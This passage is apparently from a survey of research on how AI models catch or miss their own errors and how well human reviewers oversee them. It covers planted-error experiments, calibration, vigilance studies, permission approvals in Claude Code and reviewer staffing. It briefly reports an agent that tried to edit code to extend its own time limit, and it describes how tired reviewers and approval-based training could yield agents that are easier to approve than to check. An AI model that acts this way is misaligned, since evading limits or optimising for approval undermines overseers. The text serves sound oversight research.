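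If a model gets each step of a task right with probability p and never corrects an error, its chance of completing t steps without a mistake is pᵗ. At 99% per step, that chance falls to one half after about 69 steps. The calculation assumes constant accuracy, but Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that accuracy does not stay constant. They gave models a list of words with a number for each. On every turn they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. They then rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's totals was wrong. A turn counted as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong.

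The more errors the record of earlier answers contained, the less accurate the models were on the hundredth turn. Very large models were almost perfect when the record was correct, but they too got worse when it was not. Versions of the Qwen3 model that think in writing before they answer kept the same accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their thinking did not refer back to those answers, so they may have ignored the mistakes rather than noticed them. Deleting the earlier turns also helped models that do not think first. Earlier turns are harder to ignore in a conversation, and *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites research showing that models that go wrong in a conversation do not recover.

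### Asking a model to check again

Asking a model to review its own answer can make it less accurate. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer, and then use the review to answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge fell from 75.8% to 38.1%.

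Earlier studies had reported gains from the same procedure, but they had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising, so the model never revised an answer that was already right. Under those conditions, GPT-4 rose to 97.5% in mathematics. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not judge whether their reasoning was correct. The request may also have done some harm, since asking someone to check an answer hints that it is wrong. With the most neutral of three wordings, GPT-4-Turbo ended only half a point below its original scores.

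Companies have since used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models. This training rewards models for solving problems, not for pleasing people, so it will encourage them to recheck steps in their written chain of thought if doing so helps. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, report a large improvement at finding the first wrong step in a piece of reasoning. On bracket-matching problems, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 found it 88.7% of the time, compared with 17.1% for GPT-4. On word-sorting problems, the figures were 64.3% and 35.0%.

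In their main experiment, von Recum and colleagues took correct chains of thought from nine open-weight models (which anyone can download), inserted an error or some irrelevant text, and let the same model continue. In most conditions, the models nearly always reached the right answer. They recovered less often from errors near the start, and larger models recovered more often than smaller ones. Short expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check", seem to be important, because accuracy fell when the researchers had another model paraphrase the reasoning, which removed many of these expressions. Recovery also made the reasoning longer, in some cases more than tripling its length. Every model could already solve all the problems, so the results do not cover errors on problems at the limit of a model's ability.

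Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, found much weaker recovery, although both experiments included small models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The difference is probably that the model here began with an entire line of reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, rather than a correct one with a single bad step. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped considerably, but the models still did much worse than when they solved the problem from scratch. They were also poor at recognising such reasoning as incorrect when asked directly. They usually did recognise irrelevant reasoning when asked, but often continued it when it appeared in their own thoughts.

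Tests with planted errors measure whether a model can correct a mistake, but not how often it does so in ordinary work. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 mathematical solutions from each of eight reasoning models and marked each point where the model reached a possible answer. More than 90% of the rechecking after the first one confirmed the answer, and for most models less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Rechecking made up 17% to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

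These figures somewhat understate self-correction. A model whose first answer is right has nothing to correct, and the count leaves out mistakes the model caught before reaching an answer. But the models rechecked easy problems more than hard ones, the opposite of what you would expect if the purpose were to find errors. Kang and colleagues also trained two ordinary models on solutions with different amounts of rechecking. Training on solutions with the most rechecking gave a total gain of about 4 points over training on those with the least, nearly all of it from better first answers.

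### The same error in someone else's words

A model that doesn't correct an error may not know the right answer, or may know it but fail to use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by presenting the same error in two places. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the model's own reply is made to begin with "The answer is 3." A model that corrects the user but not itself evidently knows the answer but fails to use it.

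The table shows how often 14 models without reasoning training went on to reach the right answer.

| Where the error appeared | Very simple questions | School mathematics | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the user's text | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| In the model's own text | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| In the model's own text, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |

Tsui calls the gap a blind spot and measures it as

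blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text) / (accuracy with the error in the user's text)

On the very simple questions, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42.7% when the errors were in its own text and 99.7% when they were in someone else's, a blind spot of 57%. The average blind spot for the 14 models was 64.5%. Reasoning models had almost no blind spot, and some did slightly better with errors in their own text.

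Tsui attributes the difference to training data. In five collections used to train ordinary chatbots, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. In two collections of reasoning from newer models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. To test this explanation, Tsui trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples of such reasoning. On school mathematics, the share of its own errors that the model recovered from rose from 2% to 36%, although the share for the user's errors fell from 65% to 56%. More than 98% of the training examples came from subjects other than mathematics, so the habit of self-correction can carry over to a subject that training hardly covered. Training common sense would require other habits to carry over in the same way.

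The 64.5% does not estimate how often models overlook mistakes they could fix, because Tsui planted the errors, and many were ones the models would hardly ever make. Three small models were also shown errors they had actually made and left uncorrected, but presented as the user's, and they corrected only 4% to 11%. They may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest, which attributing the errors to the user would not provide.

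The two versions also differ in more than the label, because the model can stop after an error at the end of its own reply, whereas an error in the user's message calls for a response. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, dealt with this by asking the model to audit its reasoning in every version. The wrong claim was always in the model's own thoughts, and in some versions an exact copy also appeared as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in the system's memory. Llama-3.3-70B never pointed out the arithmetic errors when they were only in its own thoughts, but it did so in 87% of tasks when a copy appeared as a memory. Claude Sonnet 4's rate rose from 53% to 93%. The label made a significant difference in 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject, though each had only 30 tasks, chosen because the model had previously failed to point out the error.

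Further tests with Qwen2.5-72B suggest that the model needs a claim to be presented outside its own thoughts in order to respond to it. Repeating the claim within its thoughts made the model only 7 points more likely to name the error. Warning it that its thoughts might contain errors made it less likely to do so, perhaps because the warning did not identify a particular claim.

A model got credit only if it named the wrong claim. Final answers improved little because the models often reached the right result without mentioning the error. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that reasoning models often answer correctly despite an error planted in their written reasoning. A silent correction is good enough for a user who wants only the answer, but worse for a person reviewing the record or an agent that later reuses the wrong figure.

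Outside labels also carry a risk. Qwen2.5-72B normally adopted a false claim labelled as memory 3% of the time, but a single instruction to treat the memory as true and not verify it raised the rate to 70%.

The effect also occurs with work that models actually did. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate code they had written. The ratings separated working from faulty code with an AUROC of 0.99 when the code appeared in a user's message in a new conversation, but 0.89 to 0.92 when the model rated it in the conversation where it had just written it. Longer reasoning did not remove the bias. This is one argument for having a different model check the work, or at least the same model in a new conversation.

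Models readily accept an error once someone points it out. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes an experiment in which six leading models tried to identify the author of a text by age, learned the correct answer and then explained their reasoning. They blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions, and DeepSeek V4 began by thanking the user in 108 of its 114. The experiment did not test whether the explanations led to better judgements afterwards.

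### Whether a model can tell what it meant to say

People sometimes catch a slip of the tongue because the word that came out is not the one they intended. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Anthropic's Claude models can do something similar. The model reads a sentence and has to reply with the word that comes to mind. Lindsey fills in the reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", then asks whether the model meant to say it. Claude Opus 4.1 usually answers that it was an accident.

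It could do this just by rereading the conversation and judging that "bread" does not fit. To find out, Lindsey altered the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Subtracting the average activations for many other words from those for "bread" leaves a pattern that represents the concept. Lindsey added this pattern while the model was processing the original sentence, before the word appeared in its reply. The text was unchanged, but the model now tended to say that it had meant to say "bread" and made up a reason. Adding the pattern after the reply had no similar effect. The model's answer therefore depends partly on an internal trace of what it had been about to say.

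The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in other models. To measure reliability in a related test, Lindsey told the model that someone might plant a concept in its activations and asked whether it detected one. With the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time and raised no false alarms in 100 trials with nothing planted. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the concept. Lindsey stresses that the ability is unreliable, that planting concepts is an unnatural situation, and that the results do not show subjective experience.

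A model that compares a word with its earlier intention can catch words that someone else inserted, or an unlikely token that it picked by chance. But it usually misses miscalculations, because the wrong number is the one it intended to write.

Other researchers have repeated the detection test on open-weight models. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that a Qwen model normally denied detecting a planted concept in its written answer, even though the probabilities it assigned to possible answers showed that it had registered the concept. The paper also describes a criticism that models cannot reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a matching change to the text, so they may be detecting only that something is odd. That would weaken the case for introspection, but noticing an anomaly requires roughly that kind of general signal. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026)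 cites work by Rivera and Africa in which a small amount of extra training raised detection to as much as 95.5%, with no false alarms, and the model named the concept 71.2% of the time. None of this work shows that a model trained to detect planted concepts also catches more of its own errors.

### Confidence as an alarm

A model might also flag its mistakes by being less confident about them. Its confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. But calibration alone does not make confidence useful as an alarm. Suppose three models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right:

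| Model | Stated confidence | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on every answer | Yes | 0.21 |
| B | 85% on 80 answers (68 right), 10% on 20 answers (2 right) | Yes | 0.12 |
| C | 95% on every answer | No | 0.27 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which 30 answers are wrong. With model B, a person who checks only the 20 low-confidence answers finds 18 of the 30 errors. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, counting 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so lower scores are better.

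*ConfidenceBench* (2026) used this score to test 15 models on 200 questions in July 2026. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than a calibrated-random baseline, because the Brier score penalizes confident errors heavily. Someone who guesses on four-option questions and always states 25% confidence scores 0.19, which is better than model C. Two models beat the human tester. Larger models and more reasoning usually produced better scores, but newer models did not always improve on older ones. Some current models therefore give useful warnings about their answers, but a user cannot tell which ones from their accuracy or release date.

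An image classifier calculates its confidence from its class scores, but a chatbot that says it is 90% sure is producing more text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models have therefore learned how people express confidence, not how often they themselves are right. This fairly describes models that haven't been trained to report their confidence accurately, but *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) shows that such training can change it. The training rewarded justified confidence and penalised confident errors. Afterwards, the model was no less accurate, and it expressed low confidence in most of the answers it still got wrong. Measurements inside the model suggested that it already had a signal of its uncertainty, and that training connected this signal to what it wrote.

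A model may also have such a signal and do nothing with it. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, measured uncertainty by how widely a model spread its probabilities over the possible next tokens. The quantity is the entropy,

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ)

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the n possible tokens. It is zero when the model is certain of the next token and highest when all are equally likely. In more than a million pieces of reasoning from small models, the model changed its approach partway through about 6% of the time. These changes seldom helped, even when entropy was high. But when the experimenters responded to high entropy by telling the model to reconsider, accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose by 8.4 points. The uncertainty was a usable warning, but something outside the model had to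 act on it.

High entropy can flag a mistake only if the model is uncertain when it is wrong. Errors that a model repeats on almost every try, like most of GPT-6.2 Astra's in *Humanity's First Exam*, are likely to come with low entropy, so a system that flags answers for a second look only when entropy is high would probably miss them.

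## What human reviewers catch and miss

People who review a model's outputs are detectors too. They catch some errors, miss others and raise false alarms.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Reviewers can miss an error because they can't tell it from a sound output, or because they are reluctant to report what they suspect. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of research on how people keep watch, dates the theory's use in that field to the early 1960s.

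Suppose each output makes the reviewer suspicious to some degree. Suspicion averages 0 for sound outputs and 2 for faulty ones, and in both cases it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Sensitivity, which psychologists write as d′, is the distance between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, so here it is 2. The threshold is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer reports an error. The table shows what this reviewer would do with 1,000 outputs, 10 of them faulty.

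| Threshold | Errors caught | Sound outputs flagged | Misses and false alarms in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 84% | 16% | 158.7 |
| 2.0 | 50% | 2.3% | 27.5 |
| 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% | 9.5 |

Sensitivity is the same in every row. If a share p of the outputs is faulty, the threshold that produces the fewest mistakes is

d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

The best threshold for reporting an error is 1 when half the outputs are faulty and about 3.3 when 1% are. A reviewer who seldom sees an error therefore has good reason to become less willing to report one. When 1% of outputs are faulty, about 95% of the reports this reviewer makes at a threshold of 1 would be false alarms. But raising the threshold to 3.3 means missing nine errors out of ten, which makes sense only if a miss is no worse than a false alarm. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the lower threshold is better.

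### Errors that seldom occur

People miss more of what they rarely see. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target in a simulated baggage search from 50% to 1%. The miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. But the number of misses per 1,000 images fell from 35 (7% of 500 targets) to 3 (30% of 10). The paper also lists later studies that found the same rise in miss rate with letters, road hazards and medical images. If the same holds for reviewing AI output, a more accurate model will make reviewers worse at catching the remaining errors, but it can still leave fewer uncaught errors.

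Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 cases with breast cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital screening service over nine months, so cancer remained almost as rare as usual. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal screening than in that session.

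People are also more likely to miss a particular kind of target when it is rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who often corrects a model's arithmetic may likewise miss an error the model rarely makes, such as citing a source that doesn't exist.

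A higher threshold is only one possible cause. People may also stop searching sooner, or pay less attention to the features that distinguish a rare target. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* mentions the simpler possibility that people who nearly always answer "absent" get into the habit of giving that answer too quickly.

### Attention over time

In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth wanted to know how long airborne radar operators could work before they began to miss signals. His participants watched a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps, one a second, and reported the rare occasions when it skipped a step. Shalev recounts in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that they missed many more skips after the first half hour, and that their performance stayed low for the rest of a two-hour session. A 30-minute break after the first half hour restored their performance completely.

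*The vigilance decrement* reproduces results from three laboratories. Within two hours, detection rates fell from about 85% to 75% in one and from roughly 70% to just over 50% in the other two.

Researchers still disagree about the reason. In 1963, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that people's thresholds rise during a watch, while Jane Mackworth and Martin Taylor found that sensitivity falls. A third possibility is that people sometimes look away or think about something else. They would then report neither real signals nor false ones, which would look in the data like a higher threshold combined with lower sensitivity. The cause matters when designing a reviewer's job, because rewarding people for reporting doubtful cases might lower their threshold but won't help if they weren't looking at the output.

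Warnings may not help either. Mackworth told some participants that an aircraft was about to enter a danger zone and that they should expect more signals, but this made no difference. A telephone message urging people to try harder sharply improved their performance, but *The vigilance decrement* attributes the benefit to the interruption itself.

### When the machine has already answered

Mackworth's participants had to find the signals themselves, but someone reviewing an AI system usually starts from its answer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes two biases that this can cause. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of checking for oneself, even when the suggestion is wrong. Anchoring makes people more likely to agree with a machine if they see its decision before forming their own.

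Mitchell and colleagues also draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's "irony of automation" from 1983. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and loses track of what is going on. The operator still has to step in when the machine fails, often in a rare situation that requires the skill and familiarity they have lost.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people check an agent that browses the web. In the first of three studies, 12 employees of a large technology company used the agent for several tasks. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six cases the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three got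 the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website, said this "kinda defeats the point", and decided to trust it anyway.

The second study compared three ways of summarising what the agent had done for participants who judged whether its finished answer was correct. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, participants recognised only 39% of the wrong answers as wrong. With a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they recognised 65%. The different summaries came with different tasks, so part of the gap may reflect how hard the tasks were. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart lists the steps without showing whether the agent carried them out properly.

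Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then added the list of requirements and assumptions to the agent's full record, with links from each item to the evidence. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the original one. Half of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy rose from 73% (35 of 48 judgements) to 77% (37 of 48) because participants wrongly rejected fewer correct answers. They caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface.

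The new interface did make checking faster. When participants caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. It also made them more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, raising their confidence from 3.6 to 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 7. One possible reason is that the interface put a green tick beside each requirement the agent said it had met, even if the agent was mistaken. With 12 participants the estimates are rough, but better presentation does not guarantee that people catch more errors.

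### Approving an agent's actions

Reviewers can also check an agent's actions before they take effect. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93% of these requests, and gave a later figure of 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

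Most of the commands are routine and even a perfect reviewer would approve them, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. A plan may be easier to judge than a command because it describes what the agent intends to do in terms of the user's request. But about 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

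To find out whether people read the requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Once in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, much like the decline Mackworth found. The danger was recognisable, because Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

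The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer would and may have been less careful. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing permission requests with its automatic check. It did not report how often testers refused safe commands, so we can't tell whether they failed to recognise the danger or never really looked. Even so, 13.6% is too low for a permission request of this kind to be the only protection against a dangerous command.

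Other evidence suggests that experienced users change how they supervise an agent rather than stop supervising it. New users of Claude Code let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that this share grows with experience. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions, in an Anthropic study that The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reprints. They seem to approve less in advance and step in when something looks wrong. The study counted interruptions, not errors caught, so it doesn't show that this way of supervising works better. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction.

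*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes interviews in which 17 developers said they supervised agents with spot checks and rules of thumb instead of full review. It also cites a comparison of ways to oversee agents that use a computer. The method affected how many problematic actions people saw more than it affected their ability to correct them.

### Checking an agent's work in a laboratory

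*The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes how scientists at a computational biology laboratory test coding agents. The report divides oversight into auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring the agent as it works, and steering it by setting instructions and limits before it starts.

Scientists auditing an agent's work found one error only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer. The agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method is to average each fly's speed, then average those figures across the group. The agent instead used one fly to represent all of them. By chance, that fly moved at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range and would have passed an automatic test.

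Such audits take a lot of work. In another study that Passi and Singh describe, five cooperating agents answered a question about which US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east. They exchanged 90 messages, and checking their reasoning would have meant reading 7,230 words.

Monitoring requires someone to pick out what matters while the agent is still working. For a task about how flies walk, the lead researcher plotted the positions of a left and a right leg. A walking fly alternates its legs, so if the two lines don't rise and fall in turn, something has already gone wrong. The plot lets a person with the right knowledge check a long calculation at a glance, but some errors would not show up. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that passes data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code then runs without an error message,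 and the plot still looks plausible. The team did not watch its agents continuously, so this example shows what a person could monitor, not how well live monitoring works.

The difficulty with steering is deciding how much to specify. If scientists give an agent only the goal and the data, it may choose an unacceptable method. If they spell out every step, they have done much of the work themselves, and the agent's success is weak evidence of its ability. Limits can also fail. When the company Sakana AI tested an agent that runs experiments, the agent sometimes tried to edit the code to extend a time limit instead of making the experiment faster.

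Passi and Singh conclude that people can intervene effectively only if they understand the system, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. Their cases come from one laboratory, and they don't report what share of errors people caught. The scientists in that laboratory were evaluating agents as a research project, so they had more time and reason to look closely than most people who use an agent to get a job done.

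### Whether oversight weakens the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone using an agent has to pursue their own goal while also judging each of the agent's steps, often from long records that appear faster than anyone can read. They begin to approve requests without thinking. Over months, they also practise the underlying work less and lose the knowledge they need to recognise mistakes, while newcomers may never acquire it. Developers who supervise coding agents already take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

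The damage could then spread to the agent if companies treat users' approvals as a sign of good work and train on them. Tired reviewers approve fluent explanations and simple summaries, so this training may produce agents whose work is easier to approve but harder to check. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility and do not test it.

Anthropic's experiment supports the claim that people pay less attention to repeated requests within a session. It is less certain that supervising agents causes a lasting loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on earlier kinds of automation, developers' accounts of their own experience, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who used language models to write essays. None of these measures whether the same people get worse at catching agents' errors over months or years. The rise in interruptions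 among experienced Claude Code users is some evidence against such a loss, but a person can interrupt more often and still lose skill.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as they happen, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. The difference between search engines and agents is real, but people might still learn to supervise agents better, especially if they move from approving single commands to judging plans.

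### What the law expects of reviewers

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight one of its main protections against the risks of AI. According to Mitchell and colleagues, overseers under the Act should be able to watch for anomalies, interpret a system's outputs, and override or reverse them, and they must also stay alert to automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues point out that such rules describe what an overseer should be able to do but barely address whether a person can realistically do it at every decision.

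Knowing about a danger did not help Mackworth's participants, so a legal duty to remain alert may not help a reviewer much either. Companies also rely on users to provide oversight. When OpenAI introduced an agent in ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control" because they could interrupt it or take over at any time. Passi and Singh reply that a pause button is useful only to someone who can tell when to press it.

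Passi and Singh warn that a human reviewer can become a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term for someone who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. Requiring human review can then make a system look safer and more accountable without catching its errors. Passi and Singh would keep human review, but they want the companies that build agents to make the agents' work easier to inspect, and the organisations that use them to give reviewers time, training and the authority to stop an agent.

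### What makes review more effective

Many attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare, have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. Showing people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at did not reduce the effect, and neither did making them wait before they answered. The effect disappeared when participants had to pick the item that most resembled the target, instead of saying whether a target was present, and they often picked the real one. But this method produces something like a false alarm whenever there is no target. When researchers added a second question about whether the chosen item really was a target, the effect returned, because people picked the right item and then decided it was not a target.

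Planted test errors have done better. Airports already use them in a system called Threat Image Projection, which adds fictitious weapons to X-ray images of bags and alerts screeners when they have found one. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T among shapes like the letter L. The T was present in 10% of 250 ordinary trials. For 50 of the students, 50 extra trials were scattered among these, all containing a T and followed by feedback. The other 52 students did their 50 extra trials in one block halfway through, also with feedback, but only half of those trials contained a T. Both groups found more of the targets in the ordinary trials than they did without the extra ones, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. An earlier experiment by Wolfe's group also found a benefit from bursts of common targets, but false alarms rose in that experiment, according to *Individual differences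 predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

Further experiments suggest that planted targets work because they make targets seem more common, and that the feedback matters less. Scattering 50 targets among the ordinary trials raised the share of trials with a target from 10% to 25%. If an AI system makes one serious error in 1,000 outputs, its operators would have to plant far more to have a similar effect, and reviewers would spend much of their time on fakes. Planted errors also help mainly with errors that resemble them. In an experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the planted targets were of that kind. Designers can plant only errors they have thought of, so this remedy has the same limitation as a list of anomalies.

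Planting errors for reviewers to find may not work better than the alternatives. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity compared with having two people read each scan. Studies of whether a second reader reduces the effect of rarity on detection have given mixed results, and a second reader costs more. But planted errors also let an organisation measure its reviewers' performance. Knowing that reviewers catch 13.6% of planted errors is much more informative than knowing only that they approve 97% of requests.

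Mitchell and colleagues recommend planted errors among many other measures. They also recommend that reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the agent's, which prevents anchoring and leaves a record for later comparison. Reviewers would take breaks, which Mackworth's results support, practise regularly without AI, and be trained in the kinds of mistakes to expect. Organisations would also make sure that reviewers don't benefit from approving the work. Mitchell and colleagues did not test the measures together, and they acknowledge that people may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI.

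Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite studies of three web agents in which people and agents working together did better than the agents alone. They also cite a review of 106 experiments, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two would have done alone. These findings are compatible because a person working with a weak agent can do better than the agent alone but worse than the person would have done alone.

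The study's participants could use a web browser while they judged the agent's answers, and many checked an answer by doing the task themselves. This may be one reason the new interface made so little difference to accuracy. Several said they would not go to so much trouble in everyday life, particularly when little was at stake.

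## Human review when there are too many outputs to check

The people who checked a web agent's answers by redoing the task had only a few to judge. A company whose system produces thousands of answers an hour cannot check them that way. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener warns that human slowness can nullify control of a fast machine, partly because people who are able to stop it may not know until too late that they should. For example, the owner of a bottle factory that runs at maximum productivity could go bankrupt on a stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

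McCallum (2020) argues in *Providing Padding Around ML/AI Models* that a company without enough people to use an override switch effectively has no override switch. Facebook and YouTube used models to find unauthorised copies of songs, but the models also flagged musicians who were lawfully playing classical pieces that were out of copyright. McCallum thinks credit card companies do better because a customer can phone at any hour and have a person release a wrongly blocked purchase within minutes. However, customers find these errors for the call centre, an advantage most reviewers lack. If the model lets a fraudulent purchase through, nobody calls until the cardholder notices it.

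### Staffing for a million outputs a day

Suppose a system produces a million outputs a day, 100 of them seriously wrong, and a person needs two minutes to review one. Reviewing everything would take about 4,170 people working eight-hour days. Most organisations would not pay for that, so they might use a detector to choose which outputs people review.

Suppose the detector catches 90% of the errors and wrongly flags 2% of the sound outputs. Each day it sends reviewers 90 errors and 19,998 sound outputs, or about 20,090 cases, which take about 84 reviewers to check. If the reviewers recognise 70% of the real errors they see, they catch 63 of the day's 100 errors. The other 37 get through, 10 because the detector missed them and 27 because the reviewers did.

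Only one flagged case in 223 is a real error, so the reviewers together spend about 667 hours a day on sound outputs and three hours on errors. If they also reject 1% of the sound outputs, they will reject 200 of them, three times the number of errors they catch.

The table shows what happens when one of the assumptions changes.

| Change to the example | Reviewers needed | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
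| None | 84 | 63 of 100 |
| Detector wrongly flags 1% of sound outputs | 42 | 63 of 100 |
| Detector wrongly flags 5% of sound outputs | 209 | 63 of 100 |
| Detector catches 99% of errors | 84 | 69 of 100 |
| Each review takes four minutes | 167 | 63 of 100 |
| System makes 10 errors a day | 83 | 6 of 10 |

The usual way of setting a detector's threshold gives a false alarm rate of about 5%. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study of a web agent took roughly four minutes to catch an error. The last row may be the most surprising, because a system that makes a tenth as many errors still needs almost as many reviewers. Most of their work is checking sound outputs that the detector flagged by mistake, so each error caught takes about ten times as much labour. A manager who sees 83 people catching six errors a day will be tempted to cut their number.

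Volume alone therefore doesn't make human review impossible. At the same recognition rate, 4,170 people reviewing everything would catch 70 errors, only seven more than the 84 reviewers do. They would probably catch fewer, because only one in 10,000 of the outputs they saw would contain an error, and people miss more of what they rarely see. But the smaller team's result depends on a detector that catches nine in ten serious errors. The best agent in Zhang and colleagues' experiment detected only a third of the silent errors in its own work. If the detector caught only a third, the reviewers would find 23 of the 100 errors.

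### Letting the system decide when to ask

A system can also choose its own cases for review, as the drive-through agent does when it calls the manager. A common way to set the rule is by cost. Let p be the probability that an output is wrong, L the loss if the error goes through, r the share of errors that reviewers recognise, and c the cost of a review. The system should then escalate when

p × r × L > c

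If a review costs $1, an error costs $500 and reviewers recognise 70% of errors, a case is worth reviewing when its chance of being wrong is above 0.29%. The flagged cases in the example have an average error rate of 0.45%. Reviewing them costs about $20,090 a day and prevents losses of $31,500. Reviewing the other 980,000 outputs would cost $980,000 and prevent losses of only $3,500, because just 10 of them are wrong. Even if each error cost $50,000, reviewing these outputs would prevent losses of only $350,000.

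When every reviewer is busy, each new request for review also delays the requests behind it. A request therefore causes more delay when the system is sending requests most often.

A more basic problem is that the rule is circular. The probability p has to come from the model or a detector. In the $500 example, a wrong answer won't be escalated if the model puts its chance of error at 0.01%. Errors that a model repeats on almost every try are probably missed this way. Lowering the threshold escalates more of the answers that the model rates as somewhat uncertain, but it doesn't help with an anomaly that the model hasn't detected at all.

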